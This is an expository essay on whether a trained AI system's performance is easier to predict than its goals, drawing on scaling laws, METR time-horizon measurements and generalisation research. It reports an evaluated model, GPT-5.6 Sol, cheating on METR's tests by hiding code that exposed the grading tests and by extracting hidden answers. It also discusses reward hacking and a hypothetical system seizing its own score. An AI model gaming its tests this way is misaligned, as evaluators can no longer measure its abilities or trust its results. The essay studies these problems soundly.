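# Predicting what a heuristic system achieves and predicting what it aims at

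## The two predictions and the dispute they come from

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems act as their builders and users intend. Much of its theory depends on two predictions, made before anyone relies on a system, about how well it will perform and what outcomes its behaviour will steer towards. With most software, the second prediction takes little effort because a programmer wrote the aim down. With neural networks, the technology behind nearly all current AI, being able to make one prediction doesn't guarantee being able to make the other. Pessimists in the field have long argued that researchers can predict how well such systems will perform but not what outcomes they will steer towards.

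A chess program's aim can be readable from its code. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described how a computer could play chess perfectly. The program follows every legal sequence of moves until the game ends, and marks each final position 1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss. It then works backwards, giving each earlier position the highest value among the positions one move later if it is the program's turn, or the lowest if it is the opponent's. On its turn, the program picks the move that leads to the highest value. No computer could finish this calculation in practice, but anyone who reads the code can tell what the program aims at, because the aim is the rule that marks a win as 1. If the 1 and the −1 were swapped, the same program would play to lose in every position, including positions no one has ever seen.

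A network that has learned chess contains no such line of code. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which together turn a position into a move. A training program starts with random weights, then repeatedly scores the network's play and adjusts the weights in the direction that would have raised the score. The programmer writes the scoring rule, but that rule is in the training program, not in the finished network. Researchers can inspect the weights, but working out an aim from them is still a research problem. Anyone can see how many games the network has played and won.

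Suppose every opponent in training resigned once they were a queen behind. A network that steers towards checkmate and one that steers towards capturing pieces could then have identical records. Against an opponent who never resigns, the second network might keep taking pawns skilfully and never deliver checkmate.

### The terms

A heuristic system is used because it works well in tests, without a derivation showing why. Trained neural networks are the main example. The behaviour of a principled algorithm, such as Shannon's exhaustive search, follows from its definition. Many real systems mix the two. Practical chess programs, for example, search only part of the tree and use rules of thumb to estimate who stands better where the search stops.

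Competence means how well a system scores on a stated measure over a stated range of situations. If situation *s* occurs with frequency *p*(*s*) and the system scores *r*(*s*) there, its competence is the sum of *p*(*s*) × *r*(*s*) over all the situations. If the frequencies change, the competence can change even though the system has not. The training distribution is the range of situations, with their frequencies, that a system learned from. Situations that never or almost never occurred in it are off-distribution, like the stubborn opponent above.

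A goal, or aim, is the outcome that a system's behaviour steers towards across changed circumstances, whether or not anyone intended it. If something blocks the usual route, a system with a goal finds another route to the same outcome. A system can have a goal in this sense without having consciousness or wishes. Motivation is whatever inside a system makes it choose some outcomes over others, which may be one goal or many competing dispositions. A propensity is a measurable tendency to act in a certain way, such as flattering users or seeking power. Researchers can count how often a model flatters people without determining what goal, if any, lies behind it.

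### Messy and principled AI

The argument about the second prediction developed around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit that was among the first groups to warn that advanced AI could be catastrophic. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleagues wanted to work out the mathematics of reasoning and decision-making before anyone built a very capable machine. Outsiders doubted the plan early on. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) transcribes a meeting where Holden Karnofsky, who later steered much of the funding for AI safety, said he often found MIRI's strategy bad and did not really know what the institute was doing or why.

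Nate Soares, then the institute's director, gave the fullest short answer in *MIRI's Approach* (2015). He first argued that creating a powerful system without understanding why it works is dangerous. He granted that trial and error had produced many useful applications of neural networks while theory lagged behind. But he thought trial and error would not be enough for a machine smarter than people, because its builders would need unusually high confidence before they tested it in the real world.

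Soares's example came from a 2002 experiment by Bird and Layzell. They used an evolutionary search, which keeps and varies the designs that score best, to find a circuit that oscillates. One winning design left out the capacitors that a human engineer would have used. It used the tracks of the circuit board as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. Soares argued that the experimenters would have missed this possibility if they had run the search on a simulated board that modelled everything they thought relevant, because nobody would have thought to simulate radio reception.

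The circuit is good evidence that search finds solutions nobody foresaw, but weaker evidence about goals. In a room without a computer, the board stops oscillating. This is a capability failure, in which a system merely performs poorly in unfamiliar conditions. The pessimists' deeper worry is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system remains skilful in new conditions but pursues something other than the intended goal.

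*MIRI's Approach* comes closer to that worry with a thought experiment about a principled algorithm. It imagines a box that shows a scene, asks questions about it and prints a score for the answers. With unlimited computing power, one could write a program that treats every computer program up to some size as a hypothesis about the box. It discards the hypotheses that contradict what it has observed, gives more weight to the simpler ones that remain, and takes whatever actions they predict will bring the highest score. If nothing can damage the box, this yields excellent answers. If the box is breakable, the best plan is very likely to open it and make it print the top score forever. A readable objective therefore does not make a system safe, but it does let Soares work out on paper what the system would do in a situation it had never encountered.

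MIRI hoped to have algorithms about which one could say the same, but with better objectives. Soares compared the field to Edgar Allan Poe, who argued in 1836 that no machine could play chess. Someone who knows only what Poe knew is not ready to write a practical chess program, because he lacks the idea of a game tree. Soares argued that people were likewise missing concepts they would need later if, even with unlimited computing power, they could not say how to program a simple goal such as making as much diamond as possible.

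Paul Christiano, who had written theoretical papers in MIRI's style before he joined OpenAI, came to disagree. Participants described the choice as one between "principled" AI, built on theories like probability theory, and "messy" AI, which a search process finds because it performs well. Both sides thought that a capable mind found by blind search would probably have values far from human ones, and that highly advanced agents would tend to gather resources and deceive their operators, but they disagreed about what to do. MIRI's side thought that without an account of why a system reasons as it does, nobody had grounds to call it aligned. The other side argued that good reasoning might be as untidy as biology, that learned systems kept beating hand-designed ones, and that researchers should therefore look for ways to align whatever techniques worked best, at least until they proved this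 impossible.

The funders leaned towards the second view. In 2017 Open Philanthropy's lead on technical AI safety thought there was about a 10 per cent chance that MIRI's theory, even if it matured, would significantly help anyone build an aligned system. He had found no case where a complete axiomatic description had helped predict or fix a problem in a real AI system, and he thought it more promising to train systems to reason in ways that people approve of. He still favoured funding MIRI at roughly its existing size, because few others would do the work.

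Nine years later, Richard Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026) concludes that Christiano was right about one part of the dispute. Christiano had used "prosaic AGI" to mean a machine of general, roughly human-level ability that people build without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks events have supported Christiano's view, because such a machine is much closer now and no deep new theory came with it. But he thinks both camps valued an understanding of intelligence mainly as a way to build an aligned machine from scratch, and so overlooked the possibility of using it to align neural networks that engineers would have built anyway.

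The vindication, if one accepts it, concerns how capable AI would come about. It does not settle the second prediction, and makes it more pressing, because the systems that matter have turned out to be heuristic.

### The pessimistic claim in four premises

The argument circulates in pieces, and no one person in this history stated it in the form below, which is a reconstruction.

1. Selection for performance makes performance predictable. Developers who keep whatever scores well can expect good scores in situations like the ones they tested.
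2. Many goals yield the same performance in training.
3. Systems with those different goals behave differently off-distribution.
4. Safety depends on how a system behaves off-distribution.

If all four hold, a record of good performance cannot by itself show that a system is safe.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise in this limited form. MIRI never argued that neural networks would fail to perform. The disagreement is about how far "situations like the ones they tested" extends. The radio circuit is a reason for caution here, because its designers could not have listed the conditions its performance depended on.

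The second premise has support from outside MIRI's circle. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You Eat* that two networks can do equally well on the training set while computing their answers in essentially different ways, and that they will generalise differently as a result. Their position paper is about computation in general. Two networks might compute differently and still steer towards the same outcome, so the claim that they would have different goals needs its own evidence.

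Critics of the pessimistic argument mostly concede that rival goals exist which fit the same training record, but they doubt that training is at all likely to produce them. Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points, yet scientists still draw useful lines through data because the simple curve is usually close enough to the truth. Training methods also have an inductive bias, a tendency to find some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. If that bias favours the intended goal strongly enough, the second premise is true but harmless. The premise is as serious as the pessimists think if the bias instead favours something easier to learn that merely coincided with the intended goal, and logic alone cannot settle which it favours.

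The third premise is partly true by definition, since two goals that never led to different behaviour would count as one goal. Its substantive claim is that the differences appear in situations a system will actually meet and are large enough to matter. Optimists tend to dispute this, arguing that a system whose goal is slightly wrong may still consult people before it does anything drastic, and that this could be good enough.

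In *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* (2026), Ngo objects to the term "goal misgeneralisation" for a different reason, which is that correct generalisation is not a well-defined concept. In the chess example, nothing in the network's games settled whether it should aim for mate or for material. The programmer's intention settled that, but it appears nowhere in the data. On this view, it is misleading to say that the piece-collecting network made an error about its training, because it extended the training in one of the ways the training allowed. If Ngo is right, the pessimistic argument is stronger, because a developer cannot fix the problem just by making the network a better learner.

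The disagreement over the fourth premise is one of degree. Soares held that extensive testing is essential but insufficient, because a very capable system may find a bad solution that its testers never imagined. More hopeful people answer that developers can widen the tested range step by step, and that weaker systems will probably fail in instructive ways before stronger ones can do great harm, though they too expect some failures to come without such warning.

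Both sides can cite recent models. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) observes that models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, on several measures, including compliance with the written specification for their behavior. The paper is an overview of one observer's intuitions, and it adds that the improvement has not kept up with the rising stakes. A pessimist can also point out that each of these measures is a scored test, so a good result shows competence at complying in the situations tested and falls under the first premise.

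That reply is fair, but anyone who uses it should be careful with evidence that points the other way. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a forum response to Ngo, credits MIRI's theorists with having predicted, before any experiments, that AI agents would have goals that are hard to predict. It counts later findings as confirmation, from the dog-filled images of Google's DeepDream program to language models that cheat to get a high score in training. DeepDream is weak evidence because it exaggerates the patterns that an image classifier has learned to detect, and such a classifier does not pursue goals. The cheating is better evidence, since it shows a model acting against its developers' intentions while remaining skilled. But once such cheating keeps recurring, developers can forecast it, and a bad propensity that they can forecast counts against the claim that nobody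 can foresee how such systems will behave.

Someone could also accept all four premises and still reject the pessimists' conclusion that goals are unpredictable. The premises concern what we can learn from a record of performance, but it may be possible to predict goals from other evidence, such as the training data, the training method or the workings of the finished network. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues take this position. They agree that standard testing cannot assure safety, and they want a statistical theory of how structure in the data shapes structure in the model. Ngo expresses similar hopes for theory in *What just happened?*. MIRI had earlier wanted machines whose aims one could derive from their design, whereas these proposals are meant to make it possible to predict the behaviour of networks that nobody designed in that sense.

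## How performance is predicted without knowing how a system works

The pessimistic argument starts from the premise that selection for performance makes performance predictable. People predict performance in three ways. They test a finished system on a sample of situations and calculate how misleading the sample could be. They fit a curve to the scores of small systems and use it to predict the score of a larger one before training it. Or they extend the trend of past releases into the future. None of these methods requires knowing how the system works, but some deserve much more trust than others.

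### Guarantees from sampling

Suppose a system either succeeds or fails in each test episode, and the episodes are independent draws from a fixed range of situations. The system succeeds in a fraction *p̂* of *n* episodes. Nobody knows its true success rate *p* over the whole range, but an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 limits how far apart the two numbers are likely to be:

P(|*p̂* − *p*| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2*n*ε²)

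For 95 per cent confidence, setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for the margin gives ε = √(ln 40 / 2*n*). With 10,000 episodes the margin is 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points. A system that passed 9,200 of them therefore has a true success rate between roughly 90.6 and 93.4 per cent. Halving the margin takes four times as many episodes.

The formula does not depend on how the system works internally, so it holds equally for a coin, Shannon's chess program and a network with a trillion weights. It can also account for selection. Developers keep the best of many candidates, and luck has usually raised the best score a little. If a developer tests 1,000 candidates on the same 10,000 fresh episodes, replacing the 40 in the formula with 40,000 gives a margin that covers all of them at once and is still only 2.3 points. The first premise, in its most limited form, is therefore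 close to a theorem.

The guarantee is weak for rare disasters. A system that never fails in 10,000 episodes could still have a failure rate of about 3 in 10,000, because a system with that rate has a 5 per cent chance of getting through them all without failing. Over a million uses, that rate would mean about 300 failures. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a disaster happens less than once in a million episodes, a tester would need about three million episodes without one.

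The theorem also applies to anything a tester can score, not just skill. With ten thousand independent conversations, a tester could estimate how often a model flatters its users to within the same 1.4 points. So if performance is easier to predict than aims, the difference has to come from situations outside the tested range or from the difficulty of scoring an aim at all, not from sampling theory.

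### Scaling laws

Hoeffding's inequality needs a finished system to test. A developer about to spend a fortune on training wants a forecast before the system exists, and for language models the usual tool is a scaling law. These models first learn to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Their loss is the average of −log *q*, where *q* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. A common form of the law is

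*L*(*C*) = *aC*^*b* + *c*

where *C* is the amount of computation used in training, usually shortened to "compute". The constants *a*, *b* and *c* come from fitting the curve to smaller models, and *b* is negative. The constant *c* is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, since nobody can predict text perfectly. If *b* were −0.05, for example, ten times more compute would remove 11 per cent of the avoidable loss, and ten thousand times more would remove 37 per cent.

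OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast of this kind. The company fitted the formula to models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, the company used the fitted formula to predict the model's final loss on internal code that was not in the training data, and the prediction was accurate.

OpenAI also forecast something closer to a useful skill, the rate at which GPT-4 would solve HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. It based the forecast on smaller models that used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The company set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and registered its predictions before training ended. Most were accurate, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. The law also described only averages, since a larger model sometimes does worse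 on an individual problem.

Extrapolating from smaller models would have badly underestimated GPT-4 on a task called Hindsight Neglect. The task asks whether a bet was worth taking, given the odds, when the outcome happened to point the other way. Among smaller models, performance had fallen as size increased, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI gave this as an example of a capability that remains hard to predict.

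Later work suggests that surprises on particular tasks are common. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined earlier experiments covering 46 tasks and found that performance followed a simple function of the loss on 18 of them, or 39 per cent. On the rest, performance fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped about, showed no trend, or stayed flat before a sudden breakthrough. Small choices in model design and test format also mattered. On CommonsenseQA, a question-answering test, one research group's models gave an erratic curve and another's gave a clean one. Both groups had trained on some of the same text, but they used different model designs and a different number of answer choices.

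A team at Apple disputes the gloomy reading. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, think much of the trouble comes from predicting in two stages, first from compute to loss and then from loss to accuracy, because the errors compound. They went straight from compute to accuracy with the formula

−log *Q* = *A* / *C*^α

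where *Q* is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing scores zero, and *A* and α are constants for each benchmark. They fitted it to their smaller models and predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times more compute. Across twelve benchmarks the average error was about 2 percentage points. It was half a point on SciQ, a set of science questions, and 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

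The two results are more compatible than their titles suggest. The Apple team trained all its models by one recipe and held the ratio of training data to model size fixed for this test. It also excluded from the fit any result within five points of the score expected from guessing, because such results are noisy. This is statistically sensible, but it leaves the formula with no data on tasks that every small model fails, where a new ability would be most surprising. A factor of 6.7 is also a short extrapolation. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tested longer ones by using models trained with less compute to predict the pass rate of the model trained with the most compute in a series. On the benchmark it used, forecasts were useful only if the largest of the lower-compute models had at least about a hundredth of the target's compute.

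Predicting performance across developers is harder still. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that models trained with similar compute can differ substantially at reasoning or following instructions. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) tried to rank 18 models from six families by their performance on hard tests of mathematics, science and programming. Ranking the models by loss on general web text gave a rank correlation with actual performance of only 0.36, where 1 would mean a perfect ranking.

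Feeding each model worked solutions written by stronger models gave much better predictions. The researchers recorded 80 statistics, such as how highly the tested model ranked the stronger model's choice at each token and how spread out the tested model's probabilities were. A weighted sum of these, tuned on some tests and then applied to others, reached a correlation of 0.81. The method works, but it relies on statistics that happened to track success on the tests used for tuning, and it doesn't explain why a model succeeds.

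### Time horizons

Most people who want to know what AI will be able to do next year have no small models to fit. They extrapolate from published results. The best-known series comes from METR, a non-profit that tests leading AI models, and it uses a measure called the time horizon. METR times human experts on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and records which of the tasks a model completes. It then fits a curve for the chance of success, which falls as the tasks get longer. In its usual form the curve is

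*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *t* is the time a human needs and *k* sets how steeply success falls off. The 50 per cent time horizon is *h*, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) gave OpenAI's o3 model a horizon of about 110 minutes. It found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. When METR (2026) repeated the measurements in January 2026 with a larger set of tasks, the doubling time was 196 days over the whole series but 89 days since 2024. Extrapolating from o3, which came out in April 2025, gives a horizon of a little over 8 hours by June 2026 at the slower rate and more than 50 hours at the faster one, and a forecaster can't tell from the trend which rate to use.

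The task suite is also running short of tasks long enough to test the leading models. The enlarged suite has 228 tasks, but only 31 of them take a human eight hours or longer. In a progress report the next month, METR (2026) described even this suite as nearly saturated, and in its running chart, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable. The human timings are noisy as well. One approach that METR (2026) tried in March suggested that correcting for this noise might cut the leading models' horizons by about 30 per cent, though the cut could be anywhere from zero to 60 per cent.

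A model's horizon also depends on the kind of task. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) reported that horizons for mathematics are fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models interpret images poorly. On one set of freelance programming jobs, the price of a job, which should reflect the hours it takes, did not correlate with whether a model could do it. METR did not know why.

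### How much of this is theory

Theory does less to predict how well a trained network will perform than pessimists sometimes claim. Hoeffding's inequality is a theorem about sampling, and nothing in it is specific to networks. A scaling law summarises measurements. OpenAI found the constants in its law by fitting, and had no principle for determining in advance which tasks would follow the curve and which, like Hindsight Neglect, would reverse direction. Lourie and colleagues call for a theory that would determine this, and meanwhile advise researchers to check each case by plotting it. A time-horizon trend has even less theoretical support, since it assumes that whatever drove past progress will continue.

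Some of the better forecasts rely even less on theory. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to predict how other networks' scores will develop. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard scaling formula. One heuristic system can therefore forecast another's performance without anyone needing to understand how either works.

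If researchers can forecast test scores without a theory of intelligence, the lack of a theory of goals does not by itself show that goals are unpredictable. Some researchers have tried to fit curves to propensities such as flattery in the same way. The main obstacle is that forecasters have no agreed score to plot for what a model's behaviour steers towards, as they do for how many programming problems it solves.

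### Performance in unfamiliar situations

The comparison so far has also been unfair, because the pessimists worry about the goals a system pursues off-distribution, while most of the successes above are predictions of performance in situations much like those the forecasters had already measured. To compare the two fairly, we also need to know whether anyone can predict competence off-distribution.

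Mathematics alone puts only a loose bound on how much a system's success rate in use can differ from its success rate in testing. If a tenth of the situations it meets are new and the rest are as before, the two rates can differ by at most ten percentage points. In general, the difference can be as large as the distance between the distributions of situations in testing and in use. If those distributions don't overlap, the success rate in use could be anything from 0 to 100 percent.

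Real systems have often been much better behaved than this worst case. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, mostly to classify images, and scored each on familiar data and on data that differed in some way. They then plotted one accuracy against the other. Because accuracy cannot go above 100 per cent, they first stretched both scales with the function *z*, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The points fell close to a straight line:

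*z*(accuracy on new data) ≈ *m* × *z*(accuracy on familiar data) + *k*

The constants *m* and *k* differ between pairs of datasets. The line accounted for 99.7 per cent of the variation between models on a new test set built the same way as CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and 98.4 per cent on satellite images from later years. Accuracy usually dropped on the new data, but by a predictable amount. Changing the type of model, the length of training or the amount of data mostly moved a model along the same line. On this evidence, someone who had scored a few dozen models on both the original and the new data could predict the next model's score on the new data from its original score alone.

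Miller and colleagues also reported exceptions. The most striking was Camelyon17, a test of spotting tumours in images of tissue. The training images came from some hospitals and the new images from another, which stained and photographed its slides differently. Models that were 95 per cent accurate on images from the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50 per cent, no better than guessing, to 95 per cent on images from the new one.

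Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) later found worse cases, which they reported in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They took ten networks already trained on Camelyon17 and retrained only the last layer of each, from ten random starting points and for one to ten passes through the data. Within almost every network, the versions that did slightly better on familiar hospitals did worse at the new one. The pattern became obvious when they used a training method that pushes models to rely on different features of the image. They also found inverse relations, to varying degrees, in four of five other datasets.

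Suppose cows usually stand on grass in the training photographs and on sand in the new ones. The more a model relies on grass to recognise cows, the better it does on photographs like the training ones and the worse it does on the new ones. Teney and colleagues think earlier studies missed such cases because they compared too narrow a range of models. When they kept only models trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, their own inverse pattern disappeared. If they are right, some of the straight lines in the literature reflect which models researchers usually build as much as how models generalise.

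Common flaws in the data, such as wrong labels, can be enough to reverse the line's slope. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) used handwritten digits whose colour usually went with the right answer. With clean labels, models that did better on familiar data also did better when colour became less informative. When some labels were wrong and training continued until the models fitted even those, the relation reversed. Stopping the training early restored the original relation. The paper found the same reversal with the satellite images behind one of Miller and colleagues' cleanest lines.

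Researchers who have a sample of the new situations can predict performance better than by extrapolating from familiar data. They train several models and count how often the models agree on the new inputs. They don't need to know the right answers, because where models disagree, some of them must be wrong. In *ODP-Bench* (2025), which compares methods of this kind, ranking models by agreement matched their true accuracy with a correlation of 0.926 on artistic renderings of familiar objects and 0.979 on microscope images of cells. This happened even though the theory behind the method assumes that a model's confidence matches its accuracy, which was not true on either dataset. The method requires inputs that someone has already collected, so it does not help with situations that nobody has thought of, which are the ones Soares had in mind when he discussed the radio circuit.

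Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) asked in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* whether a language model's doing well on one unfamiliar test predicts its doing well on another. They trained models from two families, OPT and OLMo2, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using 32 to 128 examples from one collection of sentence pairs. They then tested each model on seven other collections.

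The version of OPT with 30 billion weights scored 96.1 per cent on the collection it had learned from, 86.0 per cent on a second collection, and 49.7 per cent on a third, where guessing would have scored 50. The largest OLMo2 model scored slightly higher than OPT on the first collection, 20 points higher on the third, and 16 points lower on a fourth.

Better models tend to do better on every test, which can hide such differences. So the researchers used the score on the familiar test to predict the score on each unfamiliar one, at many points during training, and looked at how far the actual score differed from the prediction. A model that did better than expected on one unfamiliar test sometimes did better than expected on another and sometimes did worse. This varied with the pair of tests and with the model, and larger models showed no clearer pattern. The study shows that a good result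 on one unfamiliar test is weak evidence about the next, but it covers a single type of task and no model above 32 billion weights, so it may not carry over to the much larger systems of 2026.

Competence off-distribution is predictable under mild changes and often unpredictable under severe ones. This weakens the asymmetry that pessimists usually claim between skill and goals, because skill can be unpredictable too. But it should not reassure optimists much, since a developer who can predict neither what a system will aim at in a new situation nor how well it will achieve it is worse off than one who can predict only the latter. The pessimists still have a point about the kind of failure. If a tumour detector is reduced to guessing at a new hospital, its capability has failed, and a hospital that checks its results can notice this and switch it off. When a system stays skilful but pursues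 an unintended goal, the failure may be harder to notice and the system harder to stop.

### Foreseeing the win but not the moves

There is another way to predict how well a very capable system will perform in situations nobody has tested. Alignment researchers trace it to Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer who remarked that it is hard to write characters cleverer than their author. Someone watching a much stronger chess player cannot foresee that player's moves, because if he could, he could play just as well himself by making them. Yet he can be almost certain that the stronger player will win, even from a position that has never occurred before.

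This is a prediction about an unfamiliar situation, and it requires no knowledge of how the player thinks. But it does require knowing that the player is stronger and that it is playing to win. If a grandmaster is letting a child win, an onlooker who bets on the grandmaster will lose his money, even though the grandmaster is as strong as ever. An onlooker who expects the piece-collecting network to checkmate a stubborn opponent makes the same mistake about its goal, despite judging its skill correctly.

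The first premise therefore depends more than it seemed to on predicting what a system aims at. A system's abilities raise its score on a measure only when it steers towards something the measure rewards. Within the training distribution, selection ensures this, because a system that steered elsewhere would have scored badly and its developers would have changed it. Outside that distribution, anyone who predicts that a system will do well at its task is assuming that it will still attempt the task.

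In June 2026 a measurement of a real model ran into this problem. METR (2026) set out to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and found that the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had run in the same test setup. By cheating METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In some attempts Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that exposed information about the tests METR would use to grade it. In another task it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The time horizon then depended on how METR counted such attempts:

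| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, and the difference comes entirely from a decision about scoring. At the old rate of one doubling every seven months, an increase that large would take more than two and a half years. Of the two trends projected from o3, the slower gave a little over 8 hours and the faster gave more than 50. The first row fits only the slower trend, and the second row fits only the faster one.

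METR considered none of the three numbers a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure probably understates what the model can do, since a model that took a forbidden shortcut might also have been able to complete the task honestly. Discarding those attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Counting them as successes measures how well the model can get a passing mark by any available means, which is a real ability but not the one METR wanted to measure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* noted that Sol came out roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model from the rival company Anthropic, on the standard scoring. On the most generous scoring, Sol would be far ahead of anything METR can reliably measure.

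METR instead used other evidence, citing benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, to conclude that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research. That may well be right, but the trend is a poor substitute for a measurement that was meant to add to it.

The cheating does not show that Sol has a settled goal of getting high marks. Such a goal would persist when a task's instructions or wording changed, but METR believes that both also affect how often a model cheats. Whether or not Sol has such a goal, the testers had to decide what it was trying to do in each attempt before they could say how good it was.

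## Why good performance leaves the goal open

METR's testers could read GPT-5.6 Sol's submissions and see where it had taken a forbidden shortcut. But when two goals would lead a system to do exactly the same things, no one can tell from its behaviour which goal it has. The second premise of the pessimistic argument is that many goals produce the same performance in training, and the case for it begins with elementary probability.

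### The parcel robot

Suppose a company trains a robot to sort parcels between two bays, A and B. Each parcel has a printed address and a coloured label. In training, every parcel for bay A happens to have a red label and every parcel for bay B a blue one. The company wants the robot to sort by address. A robot that takes parcels with red labels to A and all others to B would score just as well, because the two rules send every training parcel to the same bay.

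Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, gives the odds between the two goals once the company has seen the record:

P(address | record) / P(colour | record) = [P(record | address) / P(record | colour)] × [P(address) / P(colour)]

The last fraction is the prior odds, meaning how much more likely the company thought one goal was than the other before it looked at the record. The fraction in square brackets before it is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the record would be under each goal. Either robot would have delivered every parcel correctly, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. Someone who began at three to one for or against "address" would still hold those odds after a million parcels.

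The ratio is exactly 1 only if the two goals make the whole record equally probable, including any mistakes. Equal average scores are not enough. A robot that reads addresses might fail on smudged ink, while one that goes by colour might fail in poor light, so the company could learn something about the robot's goal from which parcels went astray. It would learn less from a perfect record than from one with some mistakes.

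A single parcel whose address and label point to different bays would be better evidence of the robot's rule than the million. Suppose a parcel for bay A has a blue label, and either robot would follow its own rule 99 per cent of the time. If the robot takes the parcel to A, the likelihood ratio is 0.99/0.01, or 99, and odds of three to one that it delivers by address become 297 to one. Developers can therefore narrow the candidates by varying the training, provided they know what to vary. They can't eliminate every rival this way, because a robot might deliver by address unless the label is green, or unless the parcel weighs more than 40 kilograms, or until some date next year. Each of these rules fits any record in which its exception never came up.

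### Cases that the tests miss

Perhaps blue-labelled parcels for bay A do exist, but only one parcel in 10,000 is like that. The chance that 10,000 independent tests contain none of them is

(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.368

or about 37 per cent. If the company then sorts a million parcels, it will meet about a hundred of the odd ones. Real work also contains many kinds of oddity. If there are a hundred different unusual situations, each as rare as this one, 10,000 tests will miss about 37 of them on average, and the testers won't know which.

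None of this conflicts with Hoeffding's bound. The colour-sorting robot misdelivers one parcel in 10,000, so a test estimate of 100 per cent success is almost exactly right. But the company can't learn from the score where the odd parcel will go. This hardly matters in a parcel depot, where a hundred errors in a million is an excellent record. It matters where one failure can do great damage, or where something rare in testing becomes common in use, as would happen if a new supplier printed blue labels for everything it sent.

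### When training and use can be told apart

Paul Christiano, who took the "messy" side in the dispute with MIRI, thought there was a good reason why cases like the new supplier were hard. According to a colleague's record of his view, statistical guarantees are available when a system's later inputs come from the same distribution as its training inputs, but not when someone could build a classifier that tells the two sets of inputs apart fairly well. A model that will generalise and one that won't can behave alike in training and then differ arbitrarily.

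Such a pair is easy to construct. One robot delivers parcels by address. The other is the same robot with a detector that recognises the new supplier's parcels and an instruction to take them to the wrong bay. If the detector is right 99 per cent of the time, the altered robot behaves differently from the original on only 1 per cent of training parcels but on 99 per cent of the new supplier's. With a perfect detector, the two robots' training records would be identical.

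Christiano did not conclude that alignment was hopeless. He believed that almost every technical problem either can be solved or is unsolvable for an identifiable reason, and that researchers who find that reason learn what further assumption or information they need.

Learning theorists have proved results of this kind about domain adaptation, which means learning from examples in one setting in order to make predictions in another. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, studied a learner that receives examples with the right answers from the old setting and examples without answers from the new one. The answers are all yes or no. They examined three assumptions that might make success possible:

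- The inputs in the two settings are similar, by a measure of distance that depends on which rules the learner can choose from.
- Some single rule available to the learner is accurate in both settings.
- The right answer to any given input is the same in both settings. Statisticians call this covariate shift.

Earlier work had shown that similar inputs and a shared accurate rule are together enough for a learning method to do well in a new setting. Ben-David and colleagues proved that covariate shift can't replace either condition. If one is missing, then for any learning method and any number of examples, there is a possible set of right answers in the new setting for which the method has at least a 50% chance of being wrong on at least half of the new inputs.

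The parcels illustrate why the new inputs need to be similar to those in training. Suppose the new supplier puts blue labels on everything for A and red labels on everything for B. The company may have intended delivery by address or by colour, and the right answers in training were the same either way. Under either intention, the same rule is right for both the training parcels and the new ones. But on the new parcels the two intentions always require opposite deliveries, so a robot that is right about 80 per cent of them by address is right about 20 per cent by colour. Whatever the robot does, it is wrong on at least half of the new parcels under one of the two intentions.

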